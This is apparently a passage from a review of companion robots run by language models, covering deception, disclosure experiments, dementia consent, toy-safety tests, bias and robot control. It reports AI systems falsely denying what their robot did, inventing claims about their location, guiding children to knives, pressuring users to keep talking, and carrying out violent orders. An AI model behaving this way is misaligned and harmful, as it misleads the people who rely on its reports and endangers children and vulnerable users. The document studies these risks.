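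| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency | "I've been keeping track of your tablets, and you should take this one now." | Where there is a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
| 3: explicit | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | "I'd be so worried if you missed your tablet. Please take it for me." | Rare life-or-death cases |

For Level 3, Babel and colleagues suggest that a robot could talk someone out of suicide or persuade a patient to continue with medication during chemotherapy. At every level they would require explicit consent from the user or a guardian. The robot would obtain it in a conversation about its aims, methods and risks, since people often accept user agreements without reading them.

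Consent is hard to combine with deception, though. A patient who has agreed that the robot may pretend to be worried knows that it is pretending, so the plea may stop working, or may work only through the kind of involuntary reaction that Sætra calls partial deception. If a parent consents for a child, someone has to decide when to tell the child the truth, which Babel and colleagues call the "Santa Claus AI" problem.

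### Hard cases for the levels

A silent robot vacuum is at Level 0 even if its owner names it, because the framework classifies what the robot claims, not what people attribute to it. If it says "I love to vacuum!", it is at Level 3. Babel and colleagues think it could drop to Level 1 if it added that it is a robot and can't really love things. That addition corrects the claim but may not change how the owner feels about the vacuum.

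A robot with a humanlike body starts at Level 1, even if it does nothing. But Level 1 also requires the robot to be open about being a machine, which leaves a gap in the framework. A humanoid that stands silently in a lobby claims no agency, so it isn't at Level 2, but it doesn't remind anyone that it is a machine either. A chatbot can reach Level 3 through its words without having a body, and a talking robot can do the same. Because human speech counts as humanlike, no LLM-driven robot that talks can be at Level 0.

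A robot can also change level from one sentence to the next. Babel and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a NAO robot tried to influence people's guesses of how many jelly beans were in a jar. When it cited a count from "my computer vision system", the word "my" suggested agency, but "computer vision system" reminded people that it was a machine. When it said it would be happy if people used its guess, it came close to Level 3, and this appeal influenced people significantly more.

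With a language model, the designer can't check every sentence in advance. A robot might keep to Level 1 while giving reminders and then, when its owner mentions feeling lonely, say that it cares. *The Assistant Axis* also found that models moved away from their usual character in emotional conversations. Writing a level into the system prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep to it, and testing is needed to find out whether it does.

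Some personas seem to require a high level. A robot can show conscientiousness at Level 1 by double-checking a dose, but it can hardly seem anxious or easily upset without suggesting that it has feelings. A designer who specifies high neuroticism has therefore probably chosen Level 3 without realising it.

Open role-play poses a different difficulty, because the levels measure how much a robot claims, and a large claim doesn't always produce a false belief. If Ameca's Albert Einstein persona reminisced about its childhood, it would reach Level 3 by claiming a lasting self, but few users would think they had met Einstein. Coeckelbergh's idea of a shared performance describes that case better.

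### If machines might have feelings

Babel and colleagues assume in their framework that machines can't currently have emotions or intentions, and they say artificial selfhood is at present "an explicit lie." But they say in a footnote that they are agnostic about whether AI is sentient. These positions conflict, because someone who doesn't know whether a machine feels anything can't know that its claim to have feelings is false.

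If the answer is uncertain, so is the second step of the argument. Babel and colleagues define deception as deliberately changing someone's beliefs towards something known to be untrue, so a designer who is unsure doesn't meet the definition. But the designer may still be at fault. Danaher describes an account by Isaac and Bridewell in which "bullshitting", or reckless disregard for the truth, is also a form of deception. A company would fit that description if it made its robot profess love to sell subscriptions, with no evidence of whether the claim was true.

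Uncertainty also undermines the disclaimers at Level 1, since "I can't really love things" would be as unsupported as "I love you". A more defensible disclaimer would state only known facts, for example that a language model produces the robot's words and a company chose its character. Danaher also thinks people should err on the side of including too many beings in their moral concern. On that view, a scripted denial of feelings could be a serious mistake if the robot had them.

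The premise is weaker for intentions than for feelings. Danaher points out that even the simplest algorithm has a goal in the sense that it aims at some output. A robot that checks a schedule, detects a missed tablet and reminds the patient is pursuing a goal in this sense, so the Level 2 reminder in the table may be literally true. It would mislead the patient only by giving the impression that the robot cares whether they take the tablet.

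### Intent, belief or harm

Suppose a widower's companion robot says "I missed you" every morning, though nobody instructed its language model to say so. He knows the robot is a machine, enjoys the greeting and still sees his friends.

Sorell and Draper would find no deception here, because nobody intended to give him a false belief. They would object if the company had written the line to sell him an upgrade. Sparrow and Sparrow would say something is wrong if he believes that the robot missed him, even though he is happier. Sharkey and Sharkey would agree that such a belief makes it deception, but would call it wrong only if it did harm, for example by leading him to neglect his friends.

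Sætra would count even an involuntary warm feeling as partial deception, and would also consider how such greetings affect trust across society. Danaher would check whether the greeting was consistent with the rest of the robot's behaviour and whether it concealed anything. Coeckelbergh would ask whether the performance was good for the user, which in practice is close to asking whether it did harm.

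None of them would defend a company that deliberately scripted a robot's affection to sell upgrades to lonely people who believed it and went into debt. They disagree most about false comfort that is unintended and harmless. More evidence about users could show how often people hold such false beliefs and what happens to those who do, but it couldn't settle whether a harmless false belief is bad in itself.

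The remedy also depends on which of the three matters. If the widower believed the greeting, a reminder that the robot is a machine with no feelings might correct him, which would meet the Sparrows' objection. But he would learn nothing from the reminder if he already knew this and was neglecting his friends anyway.

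## What deception and disclosure do to users

Sharkey and Sharkey call deception wrong only when it does harm, so their position depends partly on whether deceptive robots damage people's trust or wellbeing. Babel and colleagues want most robots to be open about being machines, but this corrects false beliefs only if people take the information in. Researchers have tested the effects of both deception and disclosure, mostly in short experiments.

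### Experiments with lying robots

Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 experiments, published between 2010 and 2023, in which researchers programmed a robot to mislead people and measured how they reacted. The experiments had 2,663 participants, but 1,565 of them took part in a single study, and five studies had fewer than 25 each. The outcomes varied so much that the reviewers couldn't combine them into an average effect, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

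People usually trusted a robot less after it lied to them. In one experiment, a robot denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner. The 14 adult participants then gave it fewer tokens in a game that measures trust. They also rated it less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible, but no less intelligent. In a driving simulation, a robot assistant lied about whether police were nearby. 45% of the 20 in-person participants and 31% of the 341 online participants complied with its request about their speed. Their trust fell when they discovered the lie, whichever apology the robot offered.

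A loss of trust isn't always harmful, though, because someone who trusts a lying robot less is judging it more accurately. In another of the experiments, a robot gave 37 people wrong suggestions in a memory card game, and they correctly rated it less reliable. It would be worse if people then ignored good advice from honest robots or, as Sætra fears, trusted other people less. None of the 16 experiments seems to have measured trust in other people.

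Some deception had useful effects. In two studies of an exercise robot, with 92 and 121 participants, the robot either said it was pleased to meet the participant or claimed to share their exercise preferences. People did more voluntary repetitions with these robots than with one that made no social remarks. Most of them thought the robot was not deceptive, or that its deception was acceptable. In another experiment, a robot reacted with happy surprise to older adults' answers in a mental and physical exercise, even when the answers were wrong. The 34 participants performed no better than with accurate feedback, but found the task less demanding.

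People may interpret a robot's lie differently depending on whether the robot tells it or acts it out. When a robot playing rock-paper-scissors changed its hand gesture after seeing its opponent's, students saw this as deliberate cheating and judged its character more harshly. When it only announced the wrong result, they more often assumed it had made a mistake. A robot that speaks through a language model will mislead people mostly in words, so users may attribute even a deliberately scripted lie to a malfunction.

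There is much less evidence about wellbeing. In one study, a robot used its voice, gestures and posture to show emotions to 14 older adults with an average age of 76. Most felt little attachment to it and didn't grow more attached over time, but a few were strongly attached from the start and stayed that way. The participants' negative feelings decreased during the study. This is mildly reassuring, but a study of 14 people could easily miss an uncommon harm. If such a robot harmed one user in 20, about half of studies this size would include nobody who was harmed (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49).

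### False claims that nobody planned

The reviewers ran their last searches in January and March 2024 and left out deception that was accidental or that emerged without anyone programming it. Their findings therefore provide little evidence about the false statements a language model produces on its own, which may be the most common kind in newer robots.

*See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025) had 58 people assemble a structure from plastic pipes with help from an industrial robot arm. The arm spoke only about the task to half of them, and also made small talk, generated by GPT-4o, with the other half. When a participant asked whether it was the robot they had seen near an archway in another building, it replied, "Yes, that's likely me. I'm often around here." It had no information about where it was. The researchers had prompted the model to make up further details about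 the robot from a few fun facts, but they hadn't planned this claim.

People who worked with the chatty robot arm reported much more rapport with it. All 29 joined in the small talk, and they answered 87% of its questions. They took longer to finish but spent about the same amount of time working. They weren't reliably less bored or more eager to work with the robot again.

Some of them also felt obliged to keep talking. One participant couldn't explain why they hadn't simply told the robot to hand over the next pipe. Another, whose conversation continued after the task was over, said, "I feel bad stopping it". Pineda and colleagues didn't measure how common this feeling was. The software may have encouraged this feeling, because it kept asking questions and always waited for the person to end the conversation.

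Users could feel this pressure without holding a false belief, so reminding them that the arm is a machine might not relieve it, but letting the robot end the conversation probably would.

### Which lies people object to

Harm isn't the only thing people consider when they judge a robot's lie. Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people to read one of three stories and say whether they approved of the robot's behaviour, as Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes:

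| Story | Kind of deception | How participants judged it |
|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon | About the outside world | Moderately deceptive, and most approved of it |
| A robot in a shop falsely complains of pain while moving furniture, so someone asks for a person to replace it | Claims a state the robot lacks | About as deceptive, but they generally disapproved |
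| A cleaning robot secretly films a visitor | Hides a capability | The most deceptive, and the least acceptable |

Participants who approved of the care robot's lie said it spared the woman unnecessary pain. About half of those who read about the shop robot said that nothing could justify its complaint. These responses partly support Danaher's view that hidden capabilities are the most serious case, but the participants were less tolerant of false displays of feeling than Danaher is.

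However, the stories differ in more than the kind of deception. The care robot's lie is meant kindly, the shop robot's complaint makes work for someone else, and secret filming invades a visitor's privacy whatever the robot says. Participants might have approved more of a companion robot that pretended to be in pain to get a patient to rest. They were also judging other people's situations, so the survey can't show how someone with Alzheimer's would feel about the lie or how it would affect them.

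### A year-long trial of affectionate robots

A trial could test for harm by giving people who live alone the same model of companion robot for a year, with one of two randomly assigned personas. Both would be warm and attentive, but only one would claim to have feelings, for example by saying it had missed its owner. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in loneliness, the trial would need about 175 people per persona, plus extra for dropouts.

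They would also measure how often owners saw friends and family, what they spent on the robot and how far they trusted other people. To separate healthy caution from lost trust, they could check whether owners followed the robot's good advice and rejected its harmless mistakes. They would search the recorded conversations for false claims that neither prompt had asked for, since these could occur with either persona. At the end, they would explain to the owners how the robot produced its affectionate remarks, then interview them again a few months later, because some harm might begin only when people learned the truth.

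If owners of the affectionate robot became lonelier or saw less of their friends, that would be evidence of the harm Sharkey and Sharkey predict. If they did as well as the others, or better, the argument from harm would be weaker for adults like these, though Sparrow and Sparrow could still object to the false belief itself.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

The best evidence on disclosure comes from children. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) studied 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. A research assistant controlled the robot remotely.

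An experimenter sat beside each child and interrupted 14 times. She told half of the children that the robot lacked human capacities such as intelligence, emotions and self-awareness. After the story, for example, she said the story had already been in the robot's computer and that robots can only say what is in their computers. The other children heard unrelated comments of the same length, such as a remark about the creatures in fairy tales. The robot said the same things to both groups.

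| Rating (1 to 5) | Unrelated comments | Told what the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot seems alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| The robot seems humanlike | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| The robot is similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Being with it feels like having company | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust in the robot | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness to the robot | 3.89 | 3.75 (no reliable difference) |

The explanations clearly changed what the children said about the robot. Some children may only have repeated what an adult had just told them, since they answered the questions straight afterwards. Repetition is less likely to explain the fall in trust, because the experimenter told them what the robot lacked, not whether to trust it. The informed children still trusted the robot a good deal.

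The 95% interval for the difference in closeness, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a rise of about 0.1 points to a fall of nearly 0.4. The explanations could therefore have reduced closeness almost as much as they reduced trust.

In a larger experiment from the same research school, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told some of the 276 children, aged eight to ten, that it was a machine and lacked human capacities. These children did feel less close to the robot than the others, and they also trusted it less. Statistically, the change in how humanlike the robot seemed to them accounted for part of both effects. The larger sample may explain why this experiment detected a difference in closeness, but it may also matter that the children heard this information from the robot.

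Disclosure doesn't seem to rule out friendship, though. In doctoral research summarised in the University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots future friends* (2021), Van Straten concluded that children may see robots as potential friends even when they know the robots' limits. If so, a robot could offer children some of the benefits of companionship without misleading them.

### "It's a machine" and "it can't feel"

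Earlier attempts to inform children had much less effect. As van Straten and colleagues recount, one team explained a robot's technology to children and let them control the robot, but the children still felt it was a companion. In another study, children watched someone program a robot and still credited it with feelings and free will. *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent or as a Machine* reports that, in a ten-minute game, changing how researchers presented the robot only subtly changed where young children looked.

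Van Straten and colleagues suggest that those explanations addressed the wrong belief. Children can accept that people built a robot and still think it has a mind, so hearing that it is a machine doesn't contradict anything they believe, but hearing that it has no emotions does.

A disclaimer that states only known facts about how the robot works may achieve little, because similar technical explanations had little effect on children. An experiment could compare it with the blunter statement that the robot has no feelings.

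### When adults choose the personality

There seems to be no equivalent experiment with adults. The nearest evidence comes from *Customizing Robot Personality* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which made a robot's personality visibly adjustable. In the study, 79 visitors to a Chicago museum planned a party with either a humanoid NAO or a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm. Half could use sliders to set each of the Big Five traits to low, medium or high. The others met a robot with every trait fixed at medium and never saw the sliders.

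The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for differences between participants. The first number in each pair is for the fixed personality and the second is for the adjustable one.

| Rating | Both robots | Humanoid | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike social and emotional qualities | 4.64, 3.87 | 5.13, 3.60 | No reliable difference |
| Agency | 5.96, 5.14 | 6.49, 5.05 | No reliable difference |
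| Authenticity | 5.40, 4.09 | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Rapport | 5.31, 5.80 | No reliable difference | 4.72, 6.05 |

People who could set the robot's personality with sliders thought it was less of a social agent, a being with its own character and intentions. The effect was clearest for the humanoid, although the evidence that its agency rating fell more than the wheeled robot's was borderline (p = 0.053). One participant who adjusted the humanoid said "it felt odd deciding how the robot would interact with me". People who had the sliders for the wheeled robot reported more rapport, and some said they had used the sliders to make it seem more human.

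People probably learned from the sliders, correctly, that the robot's personality was a setting. But the study wasn't a test of disclosure, so it can't show that this knowledge caused the lower ratings. People with sliders also met a robot with different traits from the fixed one, and those traits may have affected the ratings. A better comparison would show everyone the sliders but let only some people move them.

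The results for rapport suggest that people can enjoy a personality they know to be artificial. When participants adjusted the robot a second time, they made it slightly more neurotic on average, and they almost certainly knew that its added anxiety came from their own changes. This fits Coeckelbergh's view of the user as a partner in the performance, at least for healthy adults in a half-hour session.

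### Robots that give themselves away

In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose that robots could also show apparently involuntary signs of deception when they tell a well-meant lie, much as a person might blink more or fidget. The researchers hope this will limit the damage to trust, and plan to test it in a problem-solving game with students.

Such signs are hard to copy from people, who show few reliable ones. The proposal cites research by Levine that found only higher vocal pitch and wider pupils to be particularly reliable signs of lying. A designer could create a perfectly reliable cue by making the robot blink rapidly whenever it lied and never otherwise, but users would have to learn what the blinking meant.

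The software would also have to detect that a statement was false. It could flag a lie that a designer had scripted, but the robot arm that claimed to stand near the archway had no record of its location to check the claim against. Esposito and colleagues cite evidence that people attribute desires or plans to a robot whose glances seem unintentional, so a nervous blink that warns users about a false statement might also persuade them that the robot feels guilty. A simple spoken correction would avoid that.

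### Testing whether disclosure lasts

All these disclosure experiments measured people's beliefs soon after the disclosure. A companion robot would behave for months as though it had a mind, which could undo the effect of one explanation.

A six-month trial in people's homes could compare four groups. The first would receive no explanation. The second would hear at the start that the robot is a machine running a language model, and the third would also hear what the robot lacks. The fourth would hear the same explanation as the third, repeated every week. The trial would include enough adults and enough children to analyse the two separately.

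Researchers would ask about situations the explanation hadn't mentioned, such as whether the robot would worry if its owner came home late, because someone who had only memorised the explanation might get these wrong. The researchers would repeat the questions after a week, three months and six months, along with measures of how close people felt to the robot and how much they relied on it. If beliefs in the third group drifted back towards those of the first but the fourth group's didn't, disclosure would work only if it were repeated regularly.

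### Dementia and informed consent

Someone with dementia who is reminded that a robot is a machine may forget within a day. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants and found that people's beliefs about a robot often changed back and forth. One person saw a robotic cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others, partly because it purred and seemed to breathe. Another spoke affectionately to a robot seal but also remarked, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet."

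Most of these robots looked like animals, and only about a quarter of the robot models could speak, so the review offers little evidence about language models. A robot that answers questions might remind people that it is a machine more easily than a purring robot cat can, but it could also make much more elaborate false claims.

Many of the studies reported better mood or less loneliness, but only nine measured changes quantitatively, and several of those found no reliable improvement in wellbeing or symptoms. False beliefs could also cause distress. Some people thought a meowing robot cat wanted something and became upset when they couldn't help it, and one person screamed and searched for a robot dog when staff took it away to clean it and change its battery.

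Researchers have paid little attention to disclosure in this setting. Only seven of the 26 studies describe how staff first introduced the robot. Staff said it was a robot in four of these studies, left the question open in two, and treated it like a human baby in one. None of the 26 reports telling participants the truth afterwards.

Wang and colleagues distinguish knowingly playing along with a robot from being unaware that there is any pretence. They explain the difference with a psychological theory of two kinds of thinking, in which people quickly and intuitively take a purring object for a cat, then correct that impression through slower thinking. In dementia, the correction may happen at some times but not others. The same person can therefore switch between playing along and being mistaken, and their behaviour may look much the same.

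This makes the consent that Babel and colleagues require hard to obtain. In medicine, informed consent requires a person to understand what they are agreeing to, not just to receive the information. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that information is enough even for healthy adults. They describe an experiment in which a robot kept urging people to continue a tedious task when they tried to quit. Almost half obeyed, although they knew they could stop at any time. Knowing that it was a machine gave some of them a reason to comply. They said they obeyed because they didn't think a robot could respond to anything unexpected.

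Someone with dementia may understand the explanation, agree to it and then forget it. If they later believe the robot is a living pet, they can't withdraw consent to a pretence they no longer recognise. Staff could repeat the explanation, but they would have to do so often. If a person remembered it for two hours, one explanation each morning would cover only a sixth of a 12-hour day. Repetition could also be cruel if the person learned each time that a pet they loved wasn't real.

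People in the early stages of dementia could say in advance whether they would want such a robot later, even if they came to think it was alive. This would respect their wishes better than leaving the decision to relatives or a care home, which may have its own reasons for wanting a calm resident. But they can't know how they will feel about the robot, so carers would still need to remove it if it caused distress. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the person's condition on the day, introducing the robot by describing what it does, and going along with a mistaken belief without encouraging it.

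A trial could test that advice by comparing each person with themselves, since beliefs vary so much from day to day. With advance consent where possible, carers would spend some weeks gently explaining what the robot was whenever a resident seemed mistaken, and other weeks changing the subject. The order would be random, and carers would stop explaining to anyone who became upset by it. Observers who didn't know which approach was in use would record distress, enjoyment and contact with other people. Residents would also say, as far as they could, what they thought the robot was and whether they wanted it to stay. Wang and colleagues found that most existing studies report these views through carers and researchers, even though many people with mild dementia can describe their own experience.

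## Safety risks of robots that speak and act through a language model

A companion robot can harm even people who understand what it is. A child who does not believe the robot is alive may still follow its directions to the kitchen knives. Some of these harms require only that the robot talk, so tests of chatbots are relevant to them. Others depend on the robot's cameras or arms, and the evidence for these harms comes mostly from simulations and a few laboratory robots.

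### Unsafe advice

The clearest evidence comes from toys that are already on sale. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four toys with built-in chatbots for its 2025 report on toy safety, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. It tested seven more for its 2026 report, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes how five of them behaved:

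| Toy | What PIRG's testers found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Gave sexually explicit answers, "a detailed 10-point list" of places to find knives, and instructions for lighting a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers and directions to batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags |
| FoloToy Kumma, a teddy bear | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
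| Curio Grok, a toy rocket | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet | Listened whenever it was on, and took photos unexpectedly |

Some of the dangerous answers would have been fine for an adult. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, listed the places where families usually keep plastic bags and added, "Let's try checking those spots." That would help an adult looking for a bin liner. R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, says AI companies design these models for adults and leave toy makers to make them safe for children.

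Manufacturers can fix some of these problems. In PIRG's 2025 tests, FoloToy's bear, Kumma, talked at length about sex and told testers where to find knives and matches. FoloToy temporarily suspended sales, and the bear did much better the next year. Alilo announced a review after its bunny failed in 2025, but the bunny failed again. The bunny's and the panda's filters became less reliable as conversations went on, which is worrying because a child might talk to such a toy all afternoon.

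Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology, found in January 2026 that more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children (Carley, 2026). *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, Carley's report, adds that another toy, the Ebloma ILY yeti, directed young children to batteries and plastic bags. The proportion of unsuitable responses depends heavily on what testers ask, so it doesn't show how often a child would hear them in ordinary play.

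The best evidence on bad advice to adults comes from text chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, the models made more factual and medical errors, especially when the user mentioned feeling sad. People may well turn to a companion robot when they are sad. A robot's body could make the errors harder to catch, because a friendly robot may put people at ease and because people can't reread spoken advice or show it to a pharmacist. Participants rated the agreeable art teacher slightly safer than the snarky one.

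### False claims about what the robot saw or did

A language model writes a reply that fits the transcript, which may not record what the robot's camera saw or whether its arm finished a job. An owner who asks whether the back door is locked could get a confident answer from a robot that has no way to check. A robot arm's false claim that it had stood near an archway hurt nobody, but a similar false claim about a gas tap or a second dose of medicine could be dangerous.

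*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved honestly and safely in response to text descriptions of the situations, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in them. One model, Fable 5.1, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in.

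The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 62% is not an estimate of how often a household robot would lie. The gap between the two formats is more informative, because a company that tested its robot's honesty only by typing questions to the model could miss the problem.

Mistakes and false denials also need different fixes. A better camera might prevent a robot from wrongly reporting that the stove is off, but it wouldn't stop a model from denying that the robot had entered a room when the model had evidence that it had. An independent log of the robot's movements would let the owner check both.

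### Biased treatment

A robot that serves several people has to decide how close to stand to each of them and whom to help first. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) examined how language models make such decisions when the prompt describes the person. They wrote 16 prompts for robot tasks, such as a rescue robot giving someone low, medium or high priority, or a factory robot deciding how far to trust a co-worker. They then inserted nearly 80 descriptions of people, covering gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

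For each prompt, they calculated how probable the model considered each permitted answer. The robot would act on the most probable one:

chosen action = the option with the highest P(option | prompt)

The versions of a prompt differed only in how they described the person, so any difference in the answers came from that description. If the answer is worse for the person, this is direct discrimination. For example, models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied".

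In a second set of tests, the researchers gave the models instructions in unrestricted everyday language. Every model accepted some instructions that were dangerous, violent or unlawful, including one to take away a person's mobility aid. A robot that accepts this instruction might physically remove the aid, whereas a chatbot would only produce an offensive sentence.

Azeem and colleagues included a personal characteristic in every prompt, even when it had nothing to do with the task. A designer could keep such details away from the software that makes decisions, but that would be difficult in a companion robot with a long-term memory, because people mention their religion or their illnesses in conversation. Bias can also enter before the language model is involved. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which the software that robots use to detect people was more likely to miss children,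 women and people with darker skin. A robot that doesn't detect a child may bump into them.

### Whom the robot helps first

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) examines how models divide a robot's attention between people in different countries. It uses nine dilemmas set in care, education and public services, each requiring a choice between many people and few, young and old, or higher and lower status. In one, a therapy robot must choose between three distressed residents with dementia and a single resident in the same condition. In another, a rehabilitation robot must choose between a chief executive and a homeless patient.

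Four models answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four prompt styles and 100 repetitions of each combination, they made 57,600 decisions.

For comparison, the researchers used the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in all four countries leaned towards sparing the larger group, the young and those of higher status, but some leaned further than others. Americans favoured the larger group much more strongly than Japanese respondents did, for example. Ng and Kasneci checked whether the models' choices put the countries in the same order:

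τ = (pairs of countries in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Scores range from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Pairs with identical choices count as neither right nor wrong. The overall score was 0.086, so the models' choices barely followed the differences between countries.

| Model | τ | Cases with no net difference between countries | Cases with the same choice all 100 times |
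|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.315 | 11.1% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.069 | 18.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 52.1% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.051 | 31.9% | 60.4% |

A low τ doesn't show that a model is unfair. A robot that helped three people before one in every country would score 0, and many people would approve of it. Japanese respondents felt less strongly about car crashes, but it isn't obvious that a robot in Japan should therefore leave the larger group waiting more often. Ng and Kasneci say the survey describes tendencies and doesn't prescribe what robots should do, and note that local norms can conflict with anti-discrimination law.

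The models' choices also varied widely, a more troubling result that doesn't depend on the survey. In the American status dilemmas, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90%. GPT-4o almost always favoured the lower-status person in the care dilemma but often favoured the higher-status person in the services one. Whether a homeless patient waits could therefore depend on which model the manufacturer bought, and an update could reverse the robot's priorities without anyone deciding that it should.

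Choices also matched the survey less often in some languages. They leaned the same way as the survey and roughly preserved its ordering of countries in 30.5% of English cases and 31.9% of Spanish ones, but in only 18.8% of Chinese and 17.3% of Japanese ones. Naming the country in the prompt left τ unchanged at 0.051. Describing local tendencies with examples raised it to 0.319, but those examples came close to giving the model the survey's results.

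Ng and Kasneci tested the models only in text, with one scenario for each combination of dilemma and setting, and newer models have replaced the four they used. They always listed the larger, younger or higher-status party first. The results barely changed when they corrected for a modest preference for the first option, but they didn't repeat the test with the order reversed.

### Pressure to keep talking

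When testers said they had to go, two of the toys in PIRG's 2025 tests sometimes discouraged them from leaving, according to a passage of the report quoted by FlowingData (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns* mentions toys that expressed sadness when a child tried to stop playing.

These tests show that some toys put pressure on users, but not that children become emotionally dependent on them, which would mean that a child keeps returning to the toy at the expense of sleep, friends or other play. PIRG's researchers did the testing themselves, and adults paid to examine a toy are unlikely to become attached to it. Among older adults, the only evidence so far comes from the study in which a few of 14 participants were strongly attached to a robot from the start. Attachment alone doesn't show dependence, since people can love a pet and still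 see their friends.

A manufacturer may have a financial reason to keep people talking to its robot. Alilo, for example, charges $4.99 a month for its bunny's chatbot. But a robot could plead with a child to stay even if nobody wanted it to, because sadness at parting may be part of how the model portrays an affectionate character.

A body probably adds to the pressure. People can ignore a chatbot by not opening the app, but a robot sits in the room and may start the conversation itself. Its owner then has to decline to talk, possibly several times a day.

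Whether this does harm depends partly on what the robot replaces. A child loses much less when an hour with a robot replaces television than when it replaces playing with friends. A survey of owners can't easily separate these cases. If owners were lonelier than other people, the robots might have made them lonely, or lonely people might have been more likely to buy one.

### Recording in the home

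A robot can answer its user without listening all the time. Botson records only after its user presses a button, but PIRG's testers found that the Curio rocket and the Ropet pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet pet also photographed a researcher in Minor Mode, a setting that its maker says stops it from taking new photos. This is close to what Danaher calls betrayal. The cause could have been a programming error, but a family using the robot would lose privacy either way.

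A robot may also send what its microphone picks up to outside companies. Botson sends OpenAI's model the whole transcript with every turn, so a remark about a neighbour's divorce in the first minute is sent again each time the user speaks. The memory that makes a robot seem more personal can keep such remarks for months. Visitors and neighbours usually haven't agreed to have this information shared or stored.

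Some products are designed to collect more data. Child safety groups that searched Amazon found toys that could copy a family member's voice or track a child's emotional growth.

Someone inside the home may also misuse the robot. Azeem and colleagues cite Winkle and Mulvihill's work on domestic abuse, which describes how an abuser might use a robot to watch or intimidate a partner, or damage a robot that the partner loves. A phone can also record someone secretly, but a robot can move around the home, and its owner may be fond of it.

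### Movements chosen by a language model

Language models control robots to very different degrees. Botson's model only selects from ready-made gestures, while in newer systems the model determines where the robot goes and what it picks up.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested models at several levels of control. When models had to direct a simulated arm's movements themselves, even the best model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Models did far better when they supervised a separate program already trained to move the arm.

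By November, the best general models could do much more. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised a task five times and kept its notes and code before trying the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor.

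Ordinary housework was much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. A robot that said "all done" after every dishwasher attempt would have been wrong 85 times out of 90. A robot could also drop a plate, and the broken pieces would be a hazard to an elderly owner that a chatbot could not create.

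Language models can also be too slow to keep a legged robot balanced. Berman and colleagues paused their simulation while the models generated low-level commands. Without the pause, balancing the robot would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 1.25 to 2.5 metres between commands, far enough to reach a toddler who had just walked in. Faster software therefore has to handle balance and emergency stops. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, also names slow commands and lower reliability as limits on safety-critical uses.

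A more capable model also makes harmful orders more likely to succeed. In September 2026, a testing group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three models controlled a real two-armed robot. Testers gave each model five plainly hazardous orders, such as stabbing a baby doll or pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, 20 times each. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, gives these results:

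| Model | Refused | Completed the harmful task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | About 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20% | 34% |
| MolmoAct2, a model built for robots | 0% | 6% |

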